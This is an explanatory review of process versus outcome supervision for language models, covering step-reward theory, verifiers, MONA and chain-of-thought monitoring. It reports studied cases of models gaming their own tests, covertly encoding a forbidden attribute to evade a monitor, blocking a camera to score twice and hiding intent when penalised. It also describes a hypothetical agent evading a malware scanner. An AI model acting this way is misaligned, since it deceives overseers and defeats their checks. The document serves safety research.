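The learner's errors can be detected even if they offset each other, provided that solutions reach and leave the same situation by different routes. If the learner overrates step 3 and underrates step 12 by the same amount, the errors cancel in any solution that contains both steps. But some solutions will contain step 3 without step 12, and the learner's ratings won't add up to their totals.

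Chains of thought rarely meet in this way, because the situation a language model faces is all the text so far, and two chains with different first lines never reach the same text again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, when discussing a related training method, that in this case covering the steps essentially means covering whole solutions. In the example, the figure is then a million again. The theorem still holds for language models, but its guarantee is much weaker.

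It also assumes that the outcome is the sum of the step rewards. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) found that under this assumption, learning from outcome labels requires more recorded solutions by a factor of $H$, the number of steps, and that no algorithm can avoid this. If a solution succeeds only when every step succeeds, as in a proof, a learner may need a number of recorded solutions that grows like $2^H$. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied learners that gather their own data by exploring. Outcome feedback was often efficient for these learners too, but they constructed a two-step problem in which it needs exponentially more samples than step feedback.

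Where the theorem's assumptions hold, it removes much of the reason to collect step labels, because a good enough algorithm could recover the same information from outcomes. Jia and colleagues suggest that any gap between step and outcome supervision in experiments probably comes from the algorithms. But the theorem gives critics no evidence that step labels do harm. It uses the true step rewards, so it doesn't cover a judge who marks down valid steps for being unfamiliar.

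### Step rewards that don't depend on approval

Jia and colleagues also proved a result that more directly supports supervising steps. A developer can score a step by how much it changes the Monte Carlo estimate of the chance of reaching the right answer. Maximising the total of these scores is equivalent to maximising success, whichever model finishes the solutions used for the estimate.

Suppose a model's estimated chance of success starts at 50%. A conventional route raises it to 70%, then 90%, then 100%. An unfamiliar route starts with a step the model can't yet continue well, so the estimate drops to 10% before rising to 60% and then 100%.

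| Route | Total of the changes | Total of the chances |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 20 + 20 + 10 = 50 | 70 + 90 + 100 = 260 |
| Unfamiliar | −40 + 50 + 40 = 50 | 10 + 60 + 100 = 170 |

If the developer rewards changes in the chances, the unfamiliar step loses 40 points and later steps regain them. If the developer rewards the chances themselves, the unfamiliar route ends up with a much lower total reward even though it works just as well. Jia and colleagues proved that rewarding the chances can lead to a worse strategy. Even when the developer rewards changes, the later gains offset the loss only if the algorithm credits each step with the rewards that follow it. An algorithm that used only the step's own score would still discourage the step.

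So supervising steps need not limit a model's reasoning, provided that the scores measure progress towards an outcome. The drawbacks are that no person approves the steps and that the developer needs measurable outcomes, which forecasting and policy often lack.

### Training runs in 2026

More recent experiments use step rewards to train the model instead of just ranking its solutions. The largest difference comes from a July 2026 comparison on GSM8K. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a model with half a billion parameters under different rewards and kept the other settings the same. With step rewards alone it got 63.73% of the test problems right, and with answer rewards alone 53.75%. (Three mixtures of the two scored between 49% and 61%.)

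The step reward is close to imitation. A step earned credit if its result matched a calculation in the reference solution, so a valid route with different intermediate numbers would have lost reward. Accuracy rose anyway, probably because grade-school problems seldom require a different route from the reference solution. The last calculation in a reference solution also usually gives the final answer, so the "step-only" reward usually gave credit for correct final answers too.

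The reasoning got worse. On a sample of 45 questions, 22% of the step-rewarded model's chains of thought were logically well formed, compared with 40% for the answer-rewarded model. The step-rewarded chains were also much too long. In their abstract, Palandye and colleagues describe the step-rewarded reasoning as more valid, but these figures suggest the opposite. They ran each condition once and call the accuracy gap indicative, not statistically confirmed.

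*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* reports smaller gains from a cleaner source of step scores. In most settings, rewarding individual tactics as well as complete proofs worked better than rewarding complete proofs alone. After this training, one 7-billion-parameter prover solved 59.2% of a set of competition problems within 64 attempts, up from 56.7%, but on a second benchmark it stayed at about 19%. The separate tactic scores matter only when a proof fails. If Lean accepts the whole proof, every tactic in it earns full reward, so an unusual proof that works loses no reward.

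Two studies of logical reasoning also support step rewards. In *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026), software checked whether each conclusion followed from its premises, and rewarding verified steps improved answer accuracy on three benchmarks with four base models. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) found that training with answer rewards alone made models worse at abductive problems, which ask for an explanation of observations. Giving a fifth of the reward weight to steps reversed the decline. However, the study's main comparisons count a solution only if its reasoning also passes a check, which tends to favour models trained with step rewards.

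In all four studies, the step scores came from a mechanical check or a match with a reference, not from a human judge or a PRM that imitates one. The results are good evidence that more frequent feedback can help a model learn, but much weaker evidence that human approval of steps has no drawbacks.

### When a right answer is not enough

A final answer is of little use as a reward for proof problems, because the problem states the conclusion and the model's task is to supply the argument. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) add in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs, and often call flawed proofs correct when asked to check them.

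DeepSeek responded by training a verifier, a model that judges proofs. Experts scored model-written proofs 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if the logic was sound overall but had small errors or omitted details, and 0 if they had a fatal flaw. The verifier learned to list a proof's problems and predict its score without seeing a reference solution. At first it could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right low score but inventing the problems it listed. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model to check whether the listed problems were real, and the average quality rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

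DeepSeek then trained the proof-writing model against the verifier. The proof's score determined 76% of the model's reward, and the rest depended on how honestly it assessed its own work, so admitting a flaw earned more reward than hiding it. As the proofs became harder to judge, DeepSeek ran the verifier many times on each one and used the confirmed problems as new training labels. In the last two rounds, this replaced human labelling entirely. *ProofVerifier* (2026) reports cutting annotation work more than twelvefold by combining agreement among several language models with human audits.

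The resulting model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with a best human score of 90. Mathematical experts graded these proofs. The scores took a lot of computing, with a pool of 64 proofs per problem, 64 checks of each proof and up to 16 rounds of revision.

This is the best example of judged reasoning being worth the effort, because answer-only training had no usable reward for these problems. The verifier gives the whole proof one score, so this isn't strictly a process reward, but a proof can't get full marks unless the verifier accepts every part of the argument. The verifier can also take half the marks from a valid proof that omits details, which pushes the model towards fuller explanations. However, experts already know solutions to competition problems,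 so a model can score 118 on the Putnam without using a method new to its judges.

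## The case that oversight is worth a weaker model

Some defenders of process supervision would give up performance even on tasks where results are easy to measure. They worry that a developer who rewards results will also reward harmful strategies that get good results, and may never find out.

In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, Karnofsky (2022) imagines a company about to build AI that could transform the world. He suggests that it train some deliberately limited systems, which would be less useful than its best models but also less dangerous. One kind would only write plans, and people would reward it for plans that made sense to them, whether or not the plans later worked.

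One of Karnofsky's examples is an AI asked to design a solar panel more than twice as cost-efficient as any existing one. It could provide baffling software and a list of instructions for factory workers, and point out that its instructions have always worked before. Or it could explain the engineering well enough for a human team to finish the job. A developer who rewards whatever works will reinforce the first kind of answer. Karnofsky wants the second kind, which means giving up any panel whose design people can't understand.

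### Why Karnofsky would never reward results

Suppose a developer rewards an AI for the money it makes. During training, the AI does something slightly dishonest, perhaps by accident, and earns a little more. Nobody notices, so the algorithm makes that behaviour more likely, and over many updates the AI learns to steal competently. If the reward instead depends only on how a plan looks before the AI carries it out, money from an unnoticed theft can't raise it. The AI can still earn undeserved reward by fooling the person who reads the plan, but Karnofsky thinks that one reading is much easier to protect than everything the AI might affect outside it.

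Karnofsky adds some detail about the audits in *All of HoldenKarnofsky's Comments + Replies*. When the auditor picks a step to score, the AI proposes several alternatives and answers detailed questions about its reasoning, and the developer trains the AI towards the alternative that looks best. The AI still has plenty of opportunity to misbehave, but training never pushes it to do so. At worst, Karnofsky says, training reinforces work that looks better to people than it is.

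Byrnes replied with an apparent counterexample, in which an AI with unrestricted internet access is researching cheaper laser sensors. It hacks into a website, reads a paywalled textbook on cutting manufacturing costs, and then proposes an excellent first step. The auditor sees only the proposal and rewards it, which also reinforces the hacking. Karnofsky answered that the developer could keep the AI away from browsers and other tools while it generates the alternatives for an audit. The reward would then reinforce only thinking the AI did when it could not do harm.

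Karnofsky doesn't think this makes an AI safe, because the AI could still pick up dangerous aims by generalising badly from harmless training. He hopes only that if training never specifically reinforces bad behaviour, "there's a chance we won't get it". That is a modest benefit if the loss of capability is as large as Byrnes expects. Karnofsky's case therefore depends on limited systems still being good enough for a few important jobs, such as improving cybersecurity, checking other AI systems and finding new ideas for making AI safe.

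### How MONA cuts off the reward

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the idea into a training method at Google DeepMind and tested it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the algorithm credits an action with its own reward and with all the rewards that follow. For action $i$ in a task of $T$ steps, leaving out any discount for delay, the credit is

$$r_i + r_{i+1} + \dots + r_T$$

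MONA cuts off everything after the first term and adds a judge's approval:

$$r_i^{I} + r_i^{A}$$

Here $r_i^{I}$ is the immediate reward for the action, and $r_i^{A}$ is the judge's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. Without the approval term, the model would learn to maximize only the immediate reward. Approval lets it learn long plans, but only plans whose value the judge can see in advance.

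The coding test in the paper shows what the cut does. A model first writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. Another model scores the tests for being valid and correct, but not for being thorough, and this score has a tenth of the weight of the score for passing them. Suppose that with ten thorough tests the code passes seven, while with ten copies of one trivial test it passes them all. (These results are invented, and the sums leave out some small penalties.)

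| Tests the model writes | Score for the tests | Score for the code | Credit for writing the tests, ordinary training | Credit for writing the tests, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Trivial | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training pushes the model towards trivial tests. Under MONA, trivial and thorough tests earn the same reward, so training doesn't push the model to make its tests easier. It doesn't push the model to make them more thorough either, because this judge doesn't score thoroughness.

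MONA limits only plans that run across several steps. A step is usually a whole turn, such as one reply in a conversation or one request to a website, and the model can reason in any way within it. If a developer treated an entire maths problem as one step and rewarded the right answer, MONA would be the same as answer-only training. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step as large as the judge can accurately evaluate, so a better judge gives the model more freedom.

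### Three tests of MONA

The coding test used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. After about 500 training updates, the ordinarily trained model had learned to write tests that incorrect code could pass. Asked for code to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model wrote code that sorted the list.

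In the loan test, the same language model summarised a loan application and then used only the summary to decide whether to accept it. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality in the summary. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A right decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could earn an average of at most 0.4 per decision.

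The ordinarily trained model learned to covertly convey nationality through the tone of the summary, and the monitor detected almost none of this. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the application listed her as Welsh, which meant the right decision was to accept, the summary described her debt-to-income ratio as "very low". When it listed her as English, the summary included a warning that she had very little disposable income.

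The last test was a game on a four-by-four grid. The model was supposed to push one box into a hole, where a camera would detect the box and end the game. But the model could block the camera with a box and then score twice.

| Test | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | High score on its own tests, low score on hidden tests | Lower score on its own tests, higher score on hidden tests |
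| Loans | Well above 0.4, using nationality | About 0.4, without using nationality |
| Camera | Blocked the camera in 91.5% of games and did the task as intended in 7.7% | Blocked the camera in 0.0% and did the task as intended in 99.9% |

The camera percentages come from data released by Google DeepMind and analysed in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026). In each of the three tests, both methods used the same reward for each step, so the ordinarily trained models cheated despite having step-level rewards. This matters for process supervision because adding step scores to normal reinforcement learning rewards a model both for looking good at each step and for getting a good result by whatever means the judge misses.

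The 99.9% camera result depends on a near-perfect judge. Farquhar and colleagues first computed the best way to play the game honestly, then used that solution to score each move. A judge who already knows the best strategy can't limit the model, so the result doesn't show how much MONA would reduce performance when the model knows more than the judge. Adding noise to the scores made the model less reliable, although it could still do well if it planned over somewhat more than one step.

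Heath replaced the perfect judge with one that had learned from examples of honest and dishonest play. In the best run the model never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Most of that drop may come from too little training, since Heath used at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment.

### What MONA gives up

A model trained with MONA won't learn harmful strategies that people can't understand, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it also won't learn "incomprehensible strategies that happen to be very good". They say AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult or impossible to achieve with MONA because the foresight behind it surprised people.

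The model can still outdo its judge to some extent. Suppose the judge accurately scores each action by how well things would go if an expert took over afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained MONA model would do at least as well as the expert, and it can do better, because it improves on the expert's choice at every step. A Go model trained this way would pick each move as though a professional were going to play the rest of the game, and it would beat that professional. But a strong move would get a low score if it paid off only through later moves the professional would never find.

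A developer can loosen the limit by changing how the judge decides:

- In the strictest version, the judge approves only actions that would help with the judge's own plan for finishing the task.
- A looser version has the judge estimate how useful the action will be in the model's hands, without seeing what the model goes on to do. Farquhar and colleagues expect this often to be the right choice, and their coding and loan tests used it.
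- The judge can also hand the prediction to something more powerful, such as a research team or a prediction market. In the loan test, though, traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward and so bid up the summaries that cheat.

Letting the judge see results would recover more capability, but it would also undo the safety benefit. When one version of the loan test had a frozen copy of the model finish each task and used its result as the approval score, the trained model went back to encoding nationality. Other defenders of process supervision use Monte Carlo estimates, which can reward an unfamiliar step without anyone recognising it because they depend on outcomes. MONA excludes these estimates for the same reason.

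Whether oversight is worth a weaker model depends on how far the developer can trust the reward. In Go, the reward is for winning, which is what the programmers wanted, so a baffling move that wins is a good move. When the reward is an imperfect measure of what the developer wants, a baffling strategy with a high score may be a discovery or an undetected cheat. Suppose a model could learn 100 such strategies, of which 95 are real discoveries worth one unit each and five are cheats. Giving up all 100 makes sense only if the average cheat does more than 19 units of harm. The harm is probably smaller than that for a coding assistant whose errors people can find and undo, but it could be far larger for an AI that could copy itself out of its developer's control.

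In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on current systems because they thought better monitoring would be enough. They made a possible exception for developers who couldn't tolerate even rare hidden failures. They wanted MONA ready for AI with strongly superhuman abilities.

### Approved text and hidden thinking

The main objection to accepting a weaker model for the sake of oversight is that the text a judge approves may not be the reasoning that produced the answer. Rewarding acceptable-looking thoughts may make this problem worse. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising a model's "bad thoughts" doesn't stop most of its misbehaviour and makes the model hide its intent. A developer could then end up with both a weaker model and a misleading record of its thinking.

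This objection largely doesn't apply to Karnofsky's version, because the auditor scores a proposal, not the thinking behind it. The developer is protected because the score can't depend on later events.

Farquhar and colleagues have a similar answer. They imagine an agent trained to make a profit that discovers it can send ransomware. A scanner catches the malicious code, so the developer adds a penalty for setting off the scanner. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent might learn to compress the code until the scanner misses it, because the money still arrives later. Under MONA, the later money adds nothing to the agent's reward, and compressing the code doesn't make the action look any better to the judge.

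This answer applies only to concealment that is rewarded in a later step. If the judge scores the thinking and the action together within one step, a model can still score higher by leaving out a thought the judge would dislike. MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a step. In the coding test, for example, a model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. So the argument supports scoring the actions an AI proposes much more than it supports scoring the thoughts that led to them.

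Hybrid rewards give some credit for the right answer, which helps new methods earn reward even when the judge is sceptical. But if earlier steps also receive that credit, it restores the incentive that MONA is designed to remove. When a task takes several steps, a developer therefore has to choose between protecting unfamiliar methods and making sure that training never reinforces a hidden strategy that works.

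### Reading the reasoning without rewarding it

If scoring a model's thoughts teaches concealment, a developer could read them without scoring them. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), who include researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, argue for this approach in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. The developer trains the model on outcomes, and a separate automated monitor reads the model's chain of thought and flags anything suspicious. The developer can then block the action, replace it with a safer one or investigate further.

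They give two reasons to expect the text to be informative. The first is that hard problems force a model to write things down. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which pass information upwards through a fixed number of layers for each word they produce. A transformer can only get a result from a late layer back to an early one by writing it out and reading it again, so a long enough sequence of dependent steps has to pass through the text. The second is that models often write out their thinking even when they don't need to. This reason is less dependable, because a model could learn to stop.

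Under this approach, no judge lowers the reward for an unfamiliar step, so training can strengthen any method that reaches the right answer. If the monitor flags a valid step, the mistake wastes some of the developer's time or blocks one action, but the model keeps the method. With a process reward, the same mistake would train the model to use the method less often.

The developer gives up several things in return:

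- Outcome rewards still reinforce harmful strategies that work, so the monitor has to catch what MONA would have given the model no reason to learn.
- The approach offers no training signal for tasks whose results nobody can measure. Korbak and colleagues accept that process supervision could help there.
- The text may become harder to read. With enough training on outcomes, models may drift away from ordinary English, and future designs may reason without writing anything down.
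- Some pressure can reach the reasoning anyway. If the developer trains final answers to look good, the same habits may spread to the chain of thought, because one model writes both. Repairing the training tasks whenever the monitor finds cheating may also favour models whose cheating it can't see.

The loan test gives another reason for caution. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality. It still hid nationality in the tone of its summaries. They suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training. So a model may conceal its reasons even when nobody penalises it for stating them. This is only indirect evidence about private reasoning, because the model had no separate place to think and the monitor read everything it wrote.

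*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) warns that recent models' growing ability to work without written reasoning is already casting doubt on the approach, but it also finds that training can make reasoning easier to monitor. In December 2025, OpenAI found no meaningful loss of monitorability (how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour) during two of its largest reinforcement learning runs, though it cautioned that much larger runs might differ.

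Some of OpenAI's tests checked whether a monitor could tell which method a model had used to solve a problem. Human experts had listed the possible methods beforehand, so the tests show that a monitor can recognise known methods, but not whether it could follow one that no expert had thought of. Leaving the reasoning unrewarded allows such methods to develop, but people who read the reasoning may not understand them.

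Even this approach may call for a somewhat weaker model. OpenAI found that a small model that reasoned for longer could nearly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. It calls the extra computing and the slight loss of ability a "monitorability tax", and says developers may have to accept it to deploy more capable models safely.

OpenAI says its training teaches a model that the chain of thought is a private space where it won't be punished for what it thinks. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* lists monitoring of that reasoning among the company's layers of defence, along with safety training, behavioural testing and code review. DeepSeek rewarded R1's reasoning text for its language and, in the final stage of reinforcement learning, also judged the harmlessness of the whole response, including the reasoning.

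A developer who promises to read a model's reasoning but not train on it may find the promise hard to keep. *Optimization around Control*, a talk about MONA, predicts that companies will struggle to release agents whose monitors keep reporting bad behaviour, for political and perhaps regulatory reasons. The easiest way to stop the reports is to train the model against the monitor, which would bring back the pressure to conceal. Korbak and colleagues don't want an absolute rule against training on the reasoning. They think a developer might reasonably use process supervision if it made a model much better aligned and only slightly harder to monitor.

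## Whether judges reject valid but unfamiliar steps

The critics' argument holds only if judges reject valid unfamiliar steps more often than valid familiar ones. Researchers have often measured how many correct steps PRMs reject, but have rarely sorted those steps by familiarity. Most of the evidence is therefore indirect, and much of it points to the opposite error, over-crediting, in which judges accept invalid steps.

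### How the bias could arise

A PRM learns from labelled examples, so it is likely to be least reliable on kinds of step that the examples rarely include. In *SOCRATIC-PRMBENCH*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) suspect that the usual training sets consist mostly of straightforward deductions, and that PRMs therefore judge rarer steps, such as splitting a problem into parts, poorly.

But a PRM that has seen few examples of a kind of step may wrongly accept such steps as well as wrongly reject them. Most of the labelled steps in PRM800K are correct, so a PRM trained on it may default to rating an unfamiliar step as correct. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* that standard training on such imbalanced labels teaches PRMs to reward steps for being fluent and plausible. If so, a PRM might readily accept an unfamiliar step written in ordinary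 prose, whether or not it is valid.

Monte Carlo labels can produce a more direct bias, because they underrate good steps that the model can't yet continue. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, had a model make eight attempts from each step and, in one version, counted the step as correct if any of them reached the right answer. Suppose a step is valid, but the model can finish the solution from there only one time in ten. The chance that all eight attempts fail is

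$$0.9^8 \approx 0.43$$

so this method would label about 43% of such steps as wrong. If the model could finish half the time, the figure would be only 0.4%. Unfamiliar steps will often be among the ones that the model finds hard to continue.

A judge that relies on a reference solution may also mark down a different method. In *REFGRADER*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade olympiad proofs. They point out that fair partial credit is hard to assign when the grader can't solve the problem using the proof's approach, even if it can solve it another way. Process rewards raise the same difficulty at every step before the last, because the judge is scoring an unfinished argument.

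Mahdavi and colleagues addressed this by giving the grader more references. The system groups known solutions by similarity, finds the group closest to the proof, and divides seven points among the main steps of the reference. On one collection of proofs, the best version cut the average grading error from 2.32 points to 1.26. But the grader treats any contradiction with the reference as an error. Two correct proofs can't contradict each other about the facts, but a grader could mistake a different definition or a temporary assumption for a contradiction. Mahdavi and colleagues report that all their graders gave 6 or 7 points to complete, correct proofs from one collection. They don't report separate results for correct proofs that used methods missing from the references.

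### What average error rates show

Li and colleagues had GPT-4o insert mistakes into correct solutions, then measured how often judges accepted bad steps and rejected good ones.

| Judge | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 22.7% | 93.0% |
| MathShepherd | 73.3% | 56.0% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 87.3% | 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 90.8% | 42.9% |
| o3-mini, an OpenAI model prompted to judge | 82.6% | 69.0% |

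Skywork-PRM-7B accepted fewer than half of the correct steps, which appears to support the critics' concern. But the low acceptance rate may partly reflect how Li and colleagues ran the PRM, for example the score they required before counting a step as accepted. They used evaluation software from *PRMBENCH* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025), which reports two very different overall scores for the same PRM, 36.2 and 65.1.

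Most other PRMs accept steps too readily. Agrawal and colleagues compared five judges on the benchmark that Song and colleagues built. Four accepted more than 80% of correct steps. Of these, the Qwen PRM accepted 95.4% but caught only 30.7% of wrong steps, and ReasonEval-7B accepted 95.5% but caught only 21.2%. The fifth judge, GenPRM-7B, accepted barely half of the correct steps.

Agrawal and colleagues consider over-crediting the more harmful error, and prove a result about choosing among finished solutions. Suppose 20% of a model's solutions are right, and the judge accepts all of those and 30% of the wrong ones. However many solutions the model writes, the chosen one will be right at most

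$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.3} \approx 45\%$$

of the time. If the judge instead rejects half of the right solutions and every wrong one, accuracy approaches 100% as the number of solutions grows. False rejections only slow the search, provided that some right solutions still pass. As with OpenAI's ranking results, this is no reassurance about training.

Training PRMs to accept fewer wrong steps could also make them reject valid ones. Agrawal and colleagues trained PRMs to score the proper next step above a later step from the same solution. They note that writing down the root of a quadratic before the intermediate simplifications "may be mathematically valid", but they use it as a bad example because it comes too early. This technique increased the training set from about 26,000 pairs to 220,000, and their full method cut the share of wrong steps accepted from 69.3% to 47.1%. But a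 PRM trained this way learns to give lower scores to steps that skip ahead, and it may well score an unfamiliar method lower for the same reason.

The source of the labels matters as much as the choice of PRM. Zhang and colleagues trained otherwise similar PRMs on labels from different sources, then tested them on whole solutions. They counted a correct solution as accepted only if the PRM found no errors in it.

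| Source of the step labels | Correct MATH solutions accepted | Correct olympiad solutions accepted | First error found in flawed olympiad solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 90.1% | 87.3% | 35.7% |
| A language model acting as judge | 94.8% | 97.1% | 24.7% |
| Monte Carlo estimates, the team's own data | 71.9% | 41.3% | 12.7% |
| Monte Carlo estimates, an older public dataset | 96.6% | 93.8% | 7.4% |

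The human labels came only from MATH problems, so the olympiad problems were less like that PRM's training data. Its acceptance rate fell by less than three points, and longer solutions may account for some of that drop. The PRM trained on the team's Monte Carlo labels rejected most of the correct olympiad solutions, as the eight-attempt calculation would predict for problems that are hard for the labelling model. An earlier version accepted only 28.0%. But the PRM trained on the older Monte Carlo data accepted nearly all solutions, correct or not, so automatic labels don't always err in the same direction.

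If a solution has seven steps and a judge decides on each one independently, accepting 87.3% of solutions corresponds to accepting about 98% of steps, and accepting 41.3% of solutions corresponds to about 88% of steps. These step rates are close to the invented ones in the earlier ten-step example, but here they compare two judges, whereas the example compared familiar and unfamiliar steps.

The average rate at which a PRM accepts valid steps can't settle the critics' claim that it rejects unfamiliar ones. Suppose 2% of the valid steps a PRM sees are unfamiliar, and it rejects all of them while accepting 97% of the rest. It would still accept 95% of valid steps overall. A PRM could also reject three-quarters of all valid steps without rejecting unfamiliar ones more often than familiar ones.

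### Tests that come closer

Li and colleagues also sorted errors by kind of reasoning. Judges did worse on steps that restate a problem, split it into parts or gather relevant facts than on steps that deduce, verify or combine results. The Qwen PRM scored nearly 80 out of 100 on combining results but no more than about 60 on splitting a problem up. Li and colleagues attribute the weaker performance to how rare such steps are in training data.

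These scores don't show that PRMs reject the rarer kinds of step, because a judge also loses points by missing errors. Rarity may not explain the scores either. General-purpose language models prompted to act as judges had much the same weaknesses as PRMs. The position of the errors could also explain the scores. In the three harder categories, the first error came on average between steps 1.5 and 3.1, compared with 5.4 to 7.2 in the easier ones. Song and colleagues found that some PRMs are worse at catching early errors than late ones, whatever the kind of reasoning.

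Song and colleagues also ran the most relevant existing test. They had QwQ, a reasoning model, write new solutions to problems that already had a correct one in PRM800K. After filtering out the bad ones, they had 165 correct alternatives. The 14 PRMs they tested scored 95.3 out of 100 on average, and people scored 96.2. Even the larger Skywork PRM, which had rejected many correct steps in the other test, scored 93.2.

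That is evidence against a strong bias, but an alternative solution may still be a familiar one. QwQ probably solved most of these school competition problems by standard methods. The test also contained no wrong steps, so a judge could score 100 by accepting every step. One small general-purpose model scored 100 on this test but only 52.6 on the whole benchmark.

A PRM can also be useful on problems far from its training data. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues used a PRM trained on mathematics to choose among computer programs. On one set of programming problems, its choices were right 86.0% of the time, compared with 84.2% for a PRM trained on code and 81.5% for a majority vote. The code PRM did slightly better on some other sets.

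They also found signs that the PRMs prefer certain patterns. They measured how similarly two responses engage the internal weights of a reference model. The similarity was 30.95 between maths responses chosen by one PRM and code responses chosen by the other, compared with 26.75 for responses chosen by neither PRM. In one example, the PRM gave higher scores to a response in which the model went back and rethought its work.

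This could be a bias towards familiar patterns or good judgment. If correct responses resemble one another more than wrong ones do, any competent judge would raise the similarity by choosing more correct responses. To tell the two apart, the team would have had to check whether PRMs rejected correct responses with unusual patterns.

### Favouritism and presentation

Judges sometimes respond to who wrote an argument or how it looks. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues had human experts and three language models grade AI solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. After controlling for the human grades, OpenAI's o4-mini gave 41.3% more points to proofs from OpenAI models than to proofs from other models.

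The other graders did not consistently favour their own developer's models. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 gave OpenAI's models 8.1% more, while OpenAI's o3-mini gave them 3.7% less. o4-mini showed favouritism by over-crediting bad proofs rather than rejecting good ones. It gave o3-mini's solutions an average of 11.1 points out of 42, while human experts gave them 0.9.

The result still matters for training, because if o4-mini was responding to a familiar style, a model whose writing drifted from that style could lose reward even when its mathematics was sound. Petrov and colleagues didn't test what caused the favouritism, but they suspect that o3-mini gave two models lower marks than the rest because those models presented their work chaotically or offered several solutions at once. The human experts had already given both models very low marks, so this is weak evidence of how o3-mini would treat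 a valid but messy proof.

### Human judges and novelty

The clearest evidence that people penalize novelty comes from research funding. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) had 142 researchers each score 15 randomly assigned medical research proposals. The reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. They also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, so unfamiliarity with a topic alone doesn't explain their harshness.

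A reviewer also can't check a research proposal the way a mathematician can check a line of algebra. Nobody knew which proposals would have worked, so a low score for a novel one may have been a mistake or a fair estimate of its risk. The study is therefore more relevant to process supervision of forecasting, policy or research plans than of mathematics.

In mathematics, there is less evidence that human judges reject valid but unfamiliar steps. People accepted nearly all the alternative solutions that Song and colleagues gave them, and the experts in the olympiad study gave points for valid approaches that their marking scheme didn't cover. OpenAI's checks on its PRM800K labellers were more one-sided. Researchers picked out steps that deserved a negative label and tested whether labellers marked them as wrong, which catches careless labellers but not those who reject anything unusual.

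### What a biased judge does to training

*Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) reports the effect of including a biased PRM's scores in the reward. The team trained URSA, an 8-billion-parameter model, on maths problems with diagrams. One version added the average step score to the outcome reward, and another gave each step its own score. Both versions were less accurate on test problems than a model trained on outcomes alone, and their responses became shorter, with fewer steps.

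The team blames the PRM's labels. Once a solution has gone wrong, later steps rarely lead to the right answer, so the PRM learned from its training data to give late steps lower scores. A model can then raise its average score by stopping sooner. In a hypothetical example, four steps scored at 0.9 average 0.9, but four more at 0.6 would lower the average to 0.75. The team says this encouraged "more passive reasoning" that relied on pattern recognition and simple shortcuts.

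According to this explanation, the PRM penalised late steps rather than unfamiliar ones. That penalty could still work against new methods, which may need long exploratory solutions before they succeed. The effect also shows that a model can adapt to a judge's bias without getting better at the task.

The URSA team then gave the PRM a smaller role. A right answer earned 1, or 0.5 if the PRM's score dropped by at least 30% from one step to the next. Wrong answers earned 0. The model averaged 58.2 on six benchmarks, compared with 54.7 before reinforcement learning. When such a drop reduced a right answer's reward to 0, the average was 56.3, which the team attributes to trusting the PRM too much.

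Even the half penalty could hold back an unfamiliar method. A method that was right 90% of the time but always caused a drop would earn 0.45 on average, less than the 0.50 for a familiar method that was right half the time and never caused a drop. The results don't show how often this happened, because the team didn't sort the penalised answers by method.

Process rewards can also encourage novelty. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) uses a logic solver to check steps in puzzles. The process part of its reward weights novel deductions at 0.40 and consistency with the solution at 0.30, and subtracts 0.15 for contradictions. Like Lean, a solver does not favor familiar steps. However, a deduction can be new to a particular solution without being a new method, and the model must translate its steps into a formal language before the solver can check them.

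### The missing experiment

A direct test would have the same judges score pairs of valid solutions to the same problem, one familiar and one unfamiliar. For example, $x^4 + 4$ can be factorised by adding and subtracting $4x^2$, which gives $(x^2+2)^2 - (2x)^2$, or by finding the four complex roots, $1 \pm i$ and $-1 \pm i$, and multiplying the linear factors in conjugate pairs. Both methods lead to $(x^2+2x+2)(x^2-2x+2)$. The two solutions would be a usable pair if one method was common in a PRM's training labels and the other was rare.

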